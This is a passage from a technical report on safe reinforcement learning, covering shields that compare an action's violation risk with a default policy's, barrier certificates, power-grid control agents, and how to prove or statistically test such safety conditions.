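The difference on the left is the action's *advantage*, although here a high value is bad. When the backup is the default policy, the rule permits an action if p_a ≤ p_0 + η, so the slack η is the most by which p_a can exceed p_0.

The condition uses a difference rather than a fixed limit on Q(s, a) because a fixed limit would block every action in states where the backup cannot prevent a violation, such as state A. In these states the difference is close to zero or negative, so the learned policy can still try actions that may be better. The backup therefore has to be safe only from the starting states.

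The violation probability in this method is discounted by a factor γ, which is equivalent to giving the run a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step. Such a run has the same expected time left at every step, so the guarantee does not need the fixed end time that the earlier induction required. If V is the violation probability with the shield in place, then

V ≤ Q_0 + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ),

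where Q_0 is the backup's estimated violation probability from the starting states. The term σ allows for estimates that are too low. It is the smallest number for which Q(s, a) + σ is at least γ times the average of Q(s′, μ) over the possible next states s′, in every safe state and for every action, with Q counted as 1 at a violation.

With γ = 0.99, a run lasts about 100 steps on average. If the estimates are exact, a slack of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 to the backup's violation probability. If each estimate may be wrong by 0.001, σ can be as high as 0.00199, which adds almost 0.2 to the bound even with no slack. Planning a few steps ahead helps only a little, since planning k steps ahead multiplies σ by γ^k, and ten steps reduce it by about 10 per cent.

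### Training a policy to work without the shield

When the shield blocks an action, the backup takes over the real system, but the learner's record of the run ends there with a reward of −1. This penalty discourages the learner from proposing such actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these records without a Lagrange multiplier. Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy, running without the shield, satisfies the same safety bound plus ε, where ε is how far training fell short of the best policy for the modified problem.

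The method can also reduce reward. The trained policy's total reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below that of any other policy, where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would have triggered the shield. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If P is 0.1 for the best policy, the bound allows a loss of 20 + ε.

The proof needs at least one permitted action in every state. Otherwise, a policy may collect reward on the way to a state where the shield blocks every action, and accept the penalty there. Any slack of zero or more guarantees a permitted action, because the lowest estimated risk among the actions is never higher than the backup's.

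In the first experiment, a simulated robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. Its backup policy was to slow down. SAILR earned more reward than the constrained training methods, produced a safer final policy and had fewer violations during training. The second experiment used a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a limit on the height of one part of its body. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the constrained methods. Its final reward was similar to that of constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm.

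One version of the half-cheetah's shield checked only the body's predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this shield probably blocked every action in some states. Versions that predicted several steps ahead, even with a somewhat inaccurate model of the robot, produced policies that were safe without a shield.

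### Learned recovery policies

SAILR depends on being given a suitable backup. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the backup, or *recovery policy*, alongside the policy that does the task. The recovery policy is trained only to minimise the probability of ever causing a violation. A violation counts the same whenever it happens, whereas SAILR discounts later harm. To handle rules that depend on the past, such as requiring a cart to sound its horn before entering a loading bay, the method adds a record of the relevant events to the state.

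At step t, the shield permits an action if the probability of a later violation, with the recovery policy taking over after that action, is below a limit ε_t. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. The step limits add up to at most the limit for the whole run, so in a long run, equal step limits are as tiny as the slack per step calculated earlier.

This condition is absolute, but it does not stop the cart from acting in state A. Every action fails the condition there, so the recovery policy takes over and, if well trained, brakes. The disadvantage is that the shield can block an action from the task policy that is safer than braking. If a new manoeuvre had a violation probability of 0.02, the shield would still block it and the cart would brake, with a violation probability of 0.05. SAILR's rule would permit the manoeuvre.

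The shield's guarantee applies from the start of training if the designer knows all the transition probabilities, but it is statistical if the software estimates them from data. For the version with no model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimates converge, but this gives little protection while the recovery policy is still learning. They report that a version for larger problems with a learned world model reliably reduced violations and earned good rewards compared with similar methods.

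A better recovery policy makes the shield more permissive, because more actions leave the system in a recoverable state. With a poor recovery policy, the shield can permit more actions only by accepting more risk. Wagener and colleagues prove a related result for relative rules with no slack. Among those that achieve the lowest possible violation probability from the start, the rule that compares actions with the safest policy leaves the learner the most freedom. The δ-shield also compares actions with the safest policy, but it uses a ratio.

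### Blending the two actions

Replacement can also disrupt learning, as Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. When a shield replaces many different proposals with the same safe action, they all have the same result, so the learner cannot tell which were nearly acceptable. The sudden switch at the boundary also makes estimates of future reward noisier.

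Their method, AutoSafe, blends the learned action with a safe one:

executed action = (1 − w) · learned action + w · safe action.

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. Blending also reduces the random variation in the learned policy's actions, so the system experiments less near danger. To set w, the designer chooses a tolerated probability that the safety margin falls below a fixed minimum. Let M and S be the mean and standard deviation of the learned action's margin above that minimum, and M_safe the margin of the safe action. When the learned action alone is too risky, the smallest sufficient weight is approximately

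w = (βS − M) / (M_safe − M + βS),

where β is 1.645 for a tolerance of 5 per cent and normally distributed margins. Suppose the cart's learned action leaves 10 centimetres to spare on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the safe action leaves 50. Then w is about 0.11, so a small correction is enough.

The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two actions. This assumption fails for the pallet, where the learned policy may steer left and the safe policy right. Either action would avoid a collision, but an equal blend of the two would drive straight into the pallet.

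M is measured against a fixed minimum, so the condition is absolute in this report's terms, although Cao and colleagues call M a "relative safety margin". The condition becomes relative if the default's margin in the current state replaces the fixed minimum. If the safe action is also the default, M_safe is then zero, so the weight is 0 when the learned action passes and 1 when it fails, which is ordinary replacement. Smooth blending needs either some slack or a safe action that is better than the default.

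### Doing nothing in a power grid

Research on power grids has produced many results on agents that compare acting with doing nothing. A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances between *substations*, where lines meet. Each line has a limit on the current it can carry without overheating, and its *loading* is its current divided by that limit. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. Operators can redirect power cheaply by changing how the lines connect inside a substation, but a large substation has tens of thousands of possible arrangements. Since 2019, the French operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents control a simulated grid in five-minute steps.

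*PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) describes an agent that first simulates doing nothing for one step. If the highest predicted loading is within a safety threshold, the agent leaves the grid alone or moves it back towards its original arrangement. Otherwise, it carries out the action its learned policy recommends and reconnects a line where possible. The agent checks only whether doing nothing stays within the threshold, and does not compare that outcome with the learned action's.

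A greedy agent also waits until loading passes a threshold, but then simulates every action on a list and takes the one predicted to give the lowest loading. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) studies such an agent with 208 actions. The table compares the two procedures in invented cases where the threshold is 0.95.

| Highest predicted loading | Case 1 | Case 2 |
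|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The learned policy's choice | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Best action on the list | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PowRL's procedure | Acts, 1.02 | Acts, 1.02 |
| Greedy, with doing nothing on the list | Acts, 0.90 | Does nothing, 0.97 |
| Greedy, without it | Acts, 0.90 | Acts, 0.99 |

Only the greedy procedure compares the results of different actions, and it checks that acting is better than doing nothing only if doing nothing is one of the actions it considers. Lehna and colleagues' agent makes this comparison explicitly when deciding whether to return the grid to its original arrangement. It simulates both reverting and keeping the present arrangement, then chooses the better option.

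Even the full comparison uses only the loading one step ahead. It does not compare the probabilities of a violation, in this case a blackout. An action that slightly lowers the highest loading now may leave the grid in a worse position an hour later.

### How the agents performed

Doing nothing is a poor default here. Chauhan and colleagues put its expected survival rate at about 24 per cent on scenarios from a 2020 competition in which an adversary disconnects lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) compares doing nothing with greedy agents and with learned agents that used proximal policy optimisation, on a grid with 14 substations. The last learned agent combined the settings that had worked best in separate tests, and the researchers trained different versions of it for the grids with and without an adversary.

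| Agent | Episodes completed, no adversary | Steps survived, no adversary | Steps survived, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 1.92% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 9.03% |
| Learned, trained without adversary | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.69% |
| Learned, trained with adversary | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.74% |
| Learned, combined settings | 94.0% | 96.9% | 8.65% |

The learned agents clearly improved on doing nothing, but the greedy agent outperformed them all. No agent completed an episode against the adversary, and van der Sar and colleagues suggest that a less severe adversary would make a more useful test.

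Doing nothing never completed an episode, so p_0 over a whole episode is close to 1, as on the winding road. Comparing p_a with p_0 is therefore useful only over a shorter horizon or with an additional limit on p_a.

The competition's scale gives 0 for doing nothing and 80 for surviving every scenario. PowRL scored 61.5 on the hidden scenarios and survived 16 of the 24 in full. The competition's winner had scored 61.1.

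Lehna and colleagues tested whether such results need learning. They improved their greedy agent by simulating each action with the loss of each of several important lines in turn, then choosing the action whose worst result was best. This raised its average score from 38.4 to 41.9 over 30 random seeds. Returning the grid to its original arrangement whenever loading was low raised the score to 48.9. A learned agent with the same additions scored 49.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

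The learned agents' main advantage is speed. In the 14-substation tests, they took about 2 milliseconds per decision, while the greedy agent took about 370 milliseconds to try up to 133 actions. A designer could combine this speed with a simulation check by having the learned policy propose one action and simulating only two options, taking that action and taking no action. At roughly 3 milliseconds per simulation, the full check would take under 10 milliseconds. PowRL already simulates taking no action, so it would need only one more simulation.

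### Whether intervention costs performance

In the power grid, restricting when the learned agent could act improved its results. Van der Sar and colleagues took agents trained to act above a loading of 0.95 and, for the final test, changed only the threshold above which they could act. The table shows the results without an adversary.

| Threshold in the test | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19.1% |
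| 0.90 | 66.7% |
| 0.95 | 87.3% |
| 0.99 | 95.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the learned agents did slightly worse than doing nothing, which survived 20.9 per cent of steps, partly because they had never trained at such low loadings. But agents trained at 0.80 also improved when the researchers raised the threshold, surviving 45.0 per cent of steps at 0.80 and 75.6 per cent at 0.99. Much of the harm apparently came from unnecessary actions. Comparing each action with doing nothing might have blocked many of them without a high threshold, though van der Sar and colleagues did not test such a check.

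The results for robots are also favourable, but most compare one safety method with another. SAILR earned at least as much reward as constrained training. Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe performed at least as well as leading safe-learning methods on simulated tasks while keeping the system as safe as standard filters did. They also trained it on a physical cart balancing a pole. These comparisons do not show how much reward a policy could have earned with no safety requirement.

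The performance lost to the shield should depend mainly on how often the best policy would trigger it, as SAILR's bound suggests. The loss was low in the power grid because the best policy usually does nothing when loading is low. It would be higher for the cart in state B, where a condition with no slack blocks braking.

### Ways the check can fail

**Wrong predictions.** The grid simulator relies on forecasts of supply and demand, so its predictions are not fully accurate. Some errors affect both sides of the comparison and partly cancel, as when the cart's software overestimates the floor's grip for every action. But choosing the best of many predictions tends to select actions whose errors make them look better than they are. Suppose 100 actions are exactly as good as doing nothing, and each prediction of loading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-looking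 action will then seem about 0.025 better than it is. A greedy agent needs a margin at least that large to avoid acting on noise.

A backup can start too late. In the 2020 competition, a line disconnected after three consecutive overloaded steps, which gave the agent 15 minutes to act. Van der Sar and colleagues expect performance to fall if the threshold rises above 1.0, because lines may disconnect before the agent acts, but they did not test this. A cart has far less time. At 3 metres per second, it travels 1.1 metres in the 370 milliseconds the greedy agent takes to make one decision. The relative condition also doesn't show that time is running out, because more actions satisfy it as the default gets worse.

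**Repeated switching.** An agent may rearrange a substation to relieve an overloaded line, then restore the original arrangement once loading is low, which overloads the line again. Lehna and colleagues' agent acts when loading is above 0.9 but restores the original arrangement only when it is below 0.8, so a small change in loading cannot trigger both. Van der Sar and colleagues describe one agent that must wait a minimum time between reversions and another that reverts only between 3 and 6 a.m. A cart that checks its actions ten times a second could alternate between braking and coasting in the same way. The designer can require a minimum time between switches, or have the shield approve a manoeuvre as a whole.

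A policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it. In the 14-substation tests without an adversary, agents survived 93.5 per cent of steps when they trained and ran with a rule for reverting to the original arrangement at loadings below 0.9. When the researchers removed the rule after training, survival fell to 58.9 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for agents that had never used it. The half-cheetah's policy also depended on its shield. SAILR's penalty for blocked proposals reduces this dependence, but only if the learner always has a permitted action to choose instead. A designer who intends to remove the filter therefore has to test the policy without it first, preferably in a simulator.

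## Proving that the condition holds

A proof covers every run that a model of the system allows, while a simulator run shows only what a policy did once. To prove an absolute condition, the designer needs an upper bound on p_a that is no higher than the limit. A relative condition usually takes two bounds, as the comparison of barrier values showed. The upper bound on p_a must be no higher than the lower bound on p_0 minus the margin.

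### Why a barrier certificate gives only an upper bound

The conditions on a stochastic barrier certificate B prevent its values from being too low but not from being too high. Setting B = 1 at every state satisfies the conditions for any system, with no growth (c = 0), but proves only that the violation probability is at most 1. A high value of B under the default may therefore mean that the default is dangerous, or only that the designer found a poor B.

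A lower bound on p_0 can come from a function with the inequalities reversed, like the function D described earlier. It can also come from a *reach-avoid certificate*, which gives a lower bound on the chance that a system reaches a target within a set time without leaving a permitted region. Chen and colleagues give conditions for such a certificate and intend it for targets that the system should reach. But if the designer makes the unsafe states the target and permits every state, the certificate gives a lower bound on p_0.

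### Calculating both probabilities in a small model

If the model is small and finite, the designer can calculate p_a and p_0 exactly instead of bounding them. Suppose the cart is always rolling, sliding, stopped or in collision with a shelf, and the horizon is three one-second steps. The table gives invented probabilities for each next state. The stopped and collision states are permanent.

| State | Action | Rolling next | Sliding next | Stopped next | Collision |
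|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | Coast (default) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rolling | Brake | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sliding | Coast (default) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. With no steps left, the violation probability is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. For each additional step, it is the average of the previous values over the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of those states. For a rolling cart with two steps left, coasting gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.23.

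| Steps left | Rolling, coasting throughout | Sliding, coasting throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.875 |

So p_0 is 0.359 for a rolling cart. A cart that brakes now and coasts afterwards collides only if braking starts a slide, so p_a = 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Braking therefore meets the condition for any margin up to 0.359 − 0.225 = 0.134.

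Programs called probabilistic model checkers automate this recursion for models with many more states. If the horizon has no end, they repeat it until the values settle, and the result depends on when they stop. In this model, a cart that coasts for ever is certain to collide eventually, but ten rounds of the recursion give a probability of only 0.857. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that this method, called value iteration, approaches the answer from below. Stopping early therefore gives a valid lower bound, which is enough for p_0, but p_a needs an upper bound. They list three refinements that provide one (interval, sound and optimistic value iteration), none of which is always the fastest. Interval iteration runs a second calculation downwards from 1 and stops when the two are close enough.

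### When a probability is known only within an interval

The designer rarely knows that braking starts a slide with a probability of exactly 0.3. Suppose tests on the floor show only that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.6. Then p_a can be anything from 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, while p_0 is still 0.359. Braking passes only if the true probability of starting a slide is below about 0.48. Further computation can't settle whether it is, because the model now includes both floors where braking is safer than taking no action and floors where it is more dangerous.

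Sometimes a proof is inconclusive only because it treats the two probabilities separately. Suppose the chance that braking starts a slide is 0.3 again, and the uncertain figure is now the chance that a sliding cart collides in each step.

| Chance that a sliding cart collides in each step | p_a (brake) | p_0 (coast) | p_0 − p_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.271 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.359 | 0.134 |
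| 0.9 | 0.297 | 0.415 | 0.118 |

The highest p_a, 0.297, is above the lowest p_0, 0.271, so bounding the two separately does not prove that braking is safer. But these two values belong to different floors, and on any single floor with a figure in this range, braking is safer by at least 0.116. Where the same unknown quantity affects both actions, the designer should bound the difference p_0 − p_a directly, as the earlier comparison of Bayesian theories did within each theory.

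### How loose a certificate can be

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) gives an example in which the certified probability of staying safe is far from the true one. A number x halves at each step and then receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe range is from 1.6 to 1.9. Even from 2.3, the next value averages 1.15, so x can land in the unsafe range only if the noise is at least nine standard deviations. After that x shrinks towards 0, and the analysis freezes x if it leaves the range from 0 to 3, so the true probability of staying safe is practically 1.

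| Certificate | Certified probability of staying safe | Upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One polynomial of degree 3 | 0.00624 | 0.994 |
| One polynomial of degree 6 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| One polynomial of degree 10 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| Two polynomials of degree 3 | 0.141 | 0.859 |
| Three polynomials of degree 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Three of degree 3, with k-induction | 0.395 | 0.605 |

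Oumer and colleagues blame the weak results on how close the reachable states are to the unsafe range. The polynomial has to be low at 2, at least 1 at 1.9, and low again around 1.15, and a polynomial of low degree cannot turn that sharply.

The last three rows show their remedy, which uses several simple functions together. The first function must be low at the start, and each one limits the average value of the next after one step. Only the last must meet the usual requirement that its average never rises. K-induction relaxes this requirement too, here by letting the last function's average rise slightly in one step if it does not rise over two. Three cubic polynomials then give a slightly better bound than one polynomial of degree 10, but the bound is still 0.605 when the actual risk is almost zero.

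Ranking actions by such bounds can put them in the wrong order, as the earlier gamble showed, and the order can also change with the degree of the polynomial. Suppose the default leads to this system, which has almost no risk of a violation, while the proposed action has a known violation probability of 0.7. With a polynomial of degree 6, the default's bound is 0.892, so the designer would wrongly choose the action. With degree 10, the bound falls to 0.611 and the designer would keep the default.

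### Barriers learned from data

The certificates above require equations for the system. Without equations, a program can learn the barrier from recorded transitions, but the proof then depends on assumptions about the data.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, did this for systems without randomness. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and repeats four steps:

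1. **Collect data.** The program tries noisy variants of the current policy's action. If none of them passes the barrier check, it uses the policy's own action.
2. **Learn a model.** Several neural networks predict the next state, and the program treats their predictions together as the set of states that might follow.
3. **Learn a barrier.** The program searches the certified region for states from which the worst predicted next state lies outside it, and adjusts the barrier to remove them.
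4. **Improve the policy.** The policy trains for more reward while staying certified by the barrier.

If the predicted set always contains the true next state, and the barrier condition holds throughout the region, the system never violates the constraint. But the search in the third step can miss a bad state, and the predicted set is only a heuristic. Luo and Ma say they do not aim for an end-to-end guarantee. In four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with two to four state variables, CRABS had no violations in four training runs per task. Earlier methods had at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simple pendulum. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier with a handmade one, the algorithm earned little reward and had many violations.

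Newer methods handle random systems and far more variables. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the barrier from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. The program estimates the average of B after an action by averaging B over recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar the recorded states and actions are to the present ones. It then adds an error allowance that depends on a precision ε. With a chosen confidence, the probability of a violation over T steps is then at most (η + cT)/ν, where η is the value of B at the start and ν is its lowest value at unsafe states. This is the earlier bound on a different scale. The guarantee assumes that the recorded transitions are independent samples and that the unknown dynamics belong to a known family of functions.

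| Simulated task | State variables | Violations during training | Certified probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 342 | 0.572 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 4,211 | 0.643 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 24 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 11 | 5,250 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 17 | 7,289 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 27 | 105,113 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 923 | 0.872 |

In tests after training, the policies had no violations in the last five tasks. They earned more reward than policies trained with four Lagrange-multiplier methods in four of those tasks, and tied with the best in the fifth, the inverted pendulum. There was no gain on the mountain car or the pendulum. The results on violations during training are less impressive, given that the method is meant for safe exploration. This may be partly because the correction only keeps the predicted next state below the unsafe level ν, which is a weaker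 requirement than the limit c on growth.

The certified figures also look too good. If the estimated average of B fails to fall at even one state, c must be at least ε times ν. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, this alone adds 1,000ε to the bound. Keeping that below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 1.2 billion recorded transitions under Majumdar and colleagues' formula for ε. Their printed formula for c takes the lowest value over all states, but the theorem needs a value high enough for every state. If the software follows the printed formula, the true guarantees are weaker than those in the table.

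All of these methods give only an upper bound on the violation probability. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) aim to give a lower bound as well. They record 1,000 runs of a trained policy, count the violations, and fit two barriers to the same runs, one strict and one lenient. They call states between the two barriers "tentatively unsafe" and train the policy further from starting points that lead to those states. "Probably approximately safe" means that the bounds hold with high confidence (here 99.9 per cent). The method assumes that every starting state is safe and that the recorded runs are typical of later use.

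| Policy | Ant: bounds on violation | CartPole: bounds on violation |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| After further training between the barriers | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| After further ordinary training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

These figures meet the two-bound requirement only if the lower bounds are valid, which is doubtful. With the ordinarily trained policy as the default, its lower bound on the Ant task is 0.20, above the new policy's upper bound of 0.18. On CartPole the gap is 0.06. Prashant and Easwaran derive the lower bounds from a theorem under which the violation probability exceeds ε with a probability of at most δ, so ε is an upper bound. Their formula for ε always gives a value above the observed share of violations, while a valid lower bound should be below it. The comparison should instead take the default's lower bound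 from an ordinary confidence interval on test runs.

### Verifying a neural policy

Even with exact values of p_a and p_0, the designer has to show that a neural network chooses an action that passes. One common method is *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each number in the network with an interval and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest possible value of each result. If the lowest possible score of a safe action is above the highest possible score of every unsafe one, the network chooses a safe action for every value in the intervals.

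These intervals always contain every possible value, but they are often much too wide. Suppose two units in a network both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, the program gives each unit the interval from 0 to 1 and concludes that the difference lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, just as the separate bounds on braking and coasting didn't account for both depending on the same floor. Such errors build up with each layer.

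Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply the method to the network's weights instead of its inputs. They start with a policy that is safe on one task and want to train it on a second without losing that safety. The designer lists every state in which some action could lead straight to a violation, and marks the safe actions there. The program then finds a range for each weight such that any network with weights in these ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state. During training on the second task, the program clips each weight back into its range after every update.

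The proof tests whether the policy gives a state's n safe actions a combined probability above n/(n + 1). If so, at least one of them has a probability above 1/(n + 1). All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. With three safe actions, the combined probability has to exceed 0.75. The guarantee holds only if the policy always takes its most probable action and every listed state has at least one safe action.

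On Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, ordinary further training left the policy safe in only 10 per cent of episodes on the original task. A standard method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60 per cent, and SafeAdapt kept it at 100 per cent. All three methods mastered the new task. On the largest grid, which had 64 squares, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the new task.

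This certificate covers the action chosen in each listed state, not a violation probability. A designer could adapt it to the relative condition by marking an action as unsafe when p_a > p_0. Every state would then have at least one permitted action, the default. If p_a assumes that the default is taken after a, and the state includes the number of steps left, the earlier induction would cover the whole run. The alternative is to put a shield around the network. The proof then concerns only the shield and its estimates, and the network may propose any action.

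### What limits the size of the system

The number of states limits the exact recursion. If the cart's model records two coordinates, a speed and a heading, and each of these four variables has 100 possible values, the model has 100 million states. Adding one person's position and velocity brings this to 10¹⁶. Anisimov and colleagues' method has the same limit because it must list every state in which a mistake is possible.

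Polynomial certificates avoid listing states, but the search becomes harder as variables are added. A polynomial of degree 10 has 11 coefficients in one variable, 1,001 in four and 43,758 in eight. Neural networks can represent more complicated barriers, but these must then be verified. Oumer and colleagues cite a case in which a program found certificates in about two minutes, but the verification software had not finished when it reached its six-hour limit.

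Learned barriers need data instead. Luo and Ma stayed with small tasks because learning a good model of a larger system takes far more transitions. The kernel method uses a matrix with a row and a column for each recorded transition, so 10,000 transitions produce 100 million entries, and the method cannot handle a billion transitions. It can run on a humanoid with 376 state variables, but a tight guarantee may need more data than it can process.

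### A proof about the model and a claim about the world

Braking passes in the cart's four-state model, regardless of what happens in the warehouse. But if the floor is wetter than the designer assumed and braking starts a slide with a probability of 0.6, p_a is really 0.45 and coasting is safer. Replacing the assumed 0.3 with the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 would have covered this floor, but the result would have been inconclusive.

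If tests place the chance of a slide in an interval with 99 per cent confidence, and the proof covers the whole interval, the conclusion also holds with 99 per cent confidence. This confidence level accounts for bad luck in the sample, but not for a floor that has changed since the tests. The argument therefore also assumes that training runs represent later use. That may be its weakest part for a cart that learns in a test hall and then moves to a warehouse, although Prashant and Easwaran call the assumption "trivial".

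A proof also assumes that the system knows which state it is in. If the model left out the person under the Cruise car, a correct proof could still have allowed the car to pull over.

The owner can check some assumptions during operation. The cart could record how often braking starts a slide and stop relying on the proof when the rate leaves the interval the proof assumes. There would then be no proof that braking is either safer or more dangerous than coasting, so the designer has to decide beforehand which the cart should do.

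## Testing the condition with data

Test runs measure how often the cart breaks the constraint on the real floor, so the owner can use them to check whether the cart's model fits the warehouse, which a proof about the model can't establish. For a relative condition, the engineer has to measure this rate with both the learned controller and the default, then show that the difference is not just due to chance. The violation probability is p_a when the learned controller makes every decision in a run, and p_0 when the cart coasts throughout.

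### The test protocol

1. **Fix the terms.** Before the first run, the engineer writes down the default, the horizon, the margin m and the distribution of starting states, for example 80 per cent dry floor and 20 per cent wet. Anyone who chooses these after seeing the results can usually find a version that passes.
2. **Fix the number of runs.** Suppose the two arms are equally safe. An engineer who checks for a significant difference ten times along the way, and stops at the first one, will find one about 19 per cent of the time instead of 5.
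3. **Run both arms.** A random draw decides whether each run uses the learned controller or the default.
4. **Report the difference.** The engineer gives p_0 − p_a with a confidence interval, both overall and for each type of state. The controller passes if the whole interval lies above m. If the interval includes m, the test has not settled the matter.

### How many runs the test needs

With n runs in each arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

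(p_0 − p_a) ± 1.96 · √([p_0(1 − p_0) + p_a(1 − p_a)] / n),

where the probabilities are the observed shares of violations. To plan the test, the engineer assumes likely values and solves for n:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_0(1 − p_0) + p_a(1 − p_a)] / (p_0 − p_a − m)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance that the test detects a real difference. For p_0 = 0.010, p_a = 0.008 and no margin, n is about 35,000 runs per arm. With a margin of 0.001, the difference to detect is halved, so n quadruples to about 140,000.

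The formula is also valid only if the runs are independent. If the engineer assigns whole days to one arm, with 100 runs a day, a humid day affects 100 runs at once. A correlation of only 0.01 between runs on the same day multiplies the required number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. Choosing the arm at random for each run separately avoids most of this problem.

A simulator can reduce the number of runs by giving both arms the same random disturbances. As before, h is the share of cases in which only the learned controller breaks the constraint, and b the share in which only the default does. Pairs with the same outcome in both arms add nothing to the difference, so the number of pairs is

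n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [b + h − (b − h)²] / (b − h − m)².

If the learned controller causes a violation in 0.1 per cent of cases and prevents one in 0.3 per cent, the difference is again 0.002, but about 7,800 pairs of runs are enough. That is 15,600 runs instead of 70,000. Vaskov and colleagues calculate their recall and discovery rate from pairs of this kind.

The number of runs saved by pairing depends on how the simulator matches the disturbances. If it draws a new friction value at each time step, a braking cart and a coasting cart get the same values at different places on the floor, so the two runs have little in common. Assigning a friction value to each place on the floor keeps them comparable. A poor match means more runs are needed, but it doesn't bias the estimate of p_0 − p_a. It does change h and b, which can't be checked in any real trial.

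### No violations, and tests with slack

A safe controller may complete all n test runs without a violation. If its probability of a violation in each run is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. Showing that p is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

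*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule to a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in such a population, so they added a control group. A relative condition also needs a control group, because the rule gives an upper bound only on p_a. If neither arm has a violation in 3,000 runs, both probabilities are probably below 0.001, but the test doesn't show which is lower.

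When a study records no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the cart's own sensors count the violations, the controller can't account for a person the sensors miss, and the test results will omit any violation involving that person. The engineer needs a separate record, such as overhead camera footage.

If the condition allows slack, the engineer has to show that p_a is less than p_0 plus the slack. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority test*. The formulas above still apply, with m negative. If both arms have a true violation probability of 0.010, a slack of 0.002 requires about 39,000 runs per arm, and a slack of 0.005 requires about 6,200.

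A controller can show "no significant difference" from the default and still fail a non-inferiority test. With 500 runs per arm, an ordinary comparison would miss a doubling of the violation probability from 0.01 to 0.02 about three times in four, so a small, careless test would make the controller look as safe as the default. In a non-inferiority test, too few runs make the controller fail.

### How an overall pass can hide a dangerous state

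Suppose that the engineer makes 35,000 runs per arm and the learned controller passes with no margin.

| Floor | Runs per arm | Violations, coasting | Violations, learned controller | p_0 − p_a, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 28,000 | 280 (1.0%) | 140 (0.5%) | 0.005 (0.004 to 0.006) |
| Wet | 7,000 | 70 (1.0%) | 140 (2.0%) | −0.010 (−0.014 to −0.006) |
| All | 35,000 | 350 (1.0%) | 280 (0.8%) | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |

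The controller doubles the risk on wet floor, but it still clearly passes overall because it halves the risk on dry floor, where four in five runs take place. Coasting on wet floor, as in the earlier example with a floor sensor, would lower the overall violation probability from 0.008 to 0.006.

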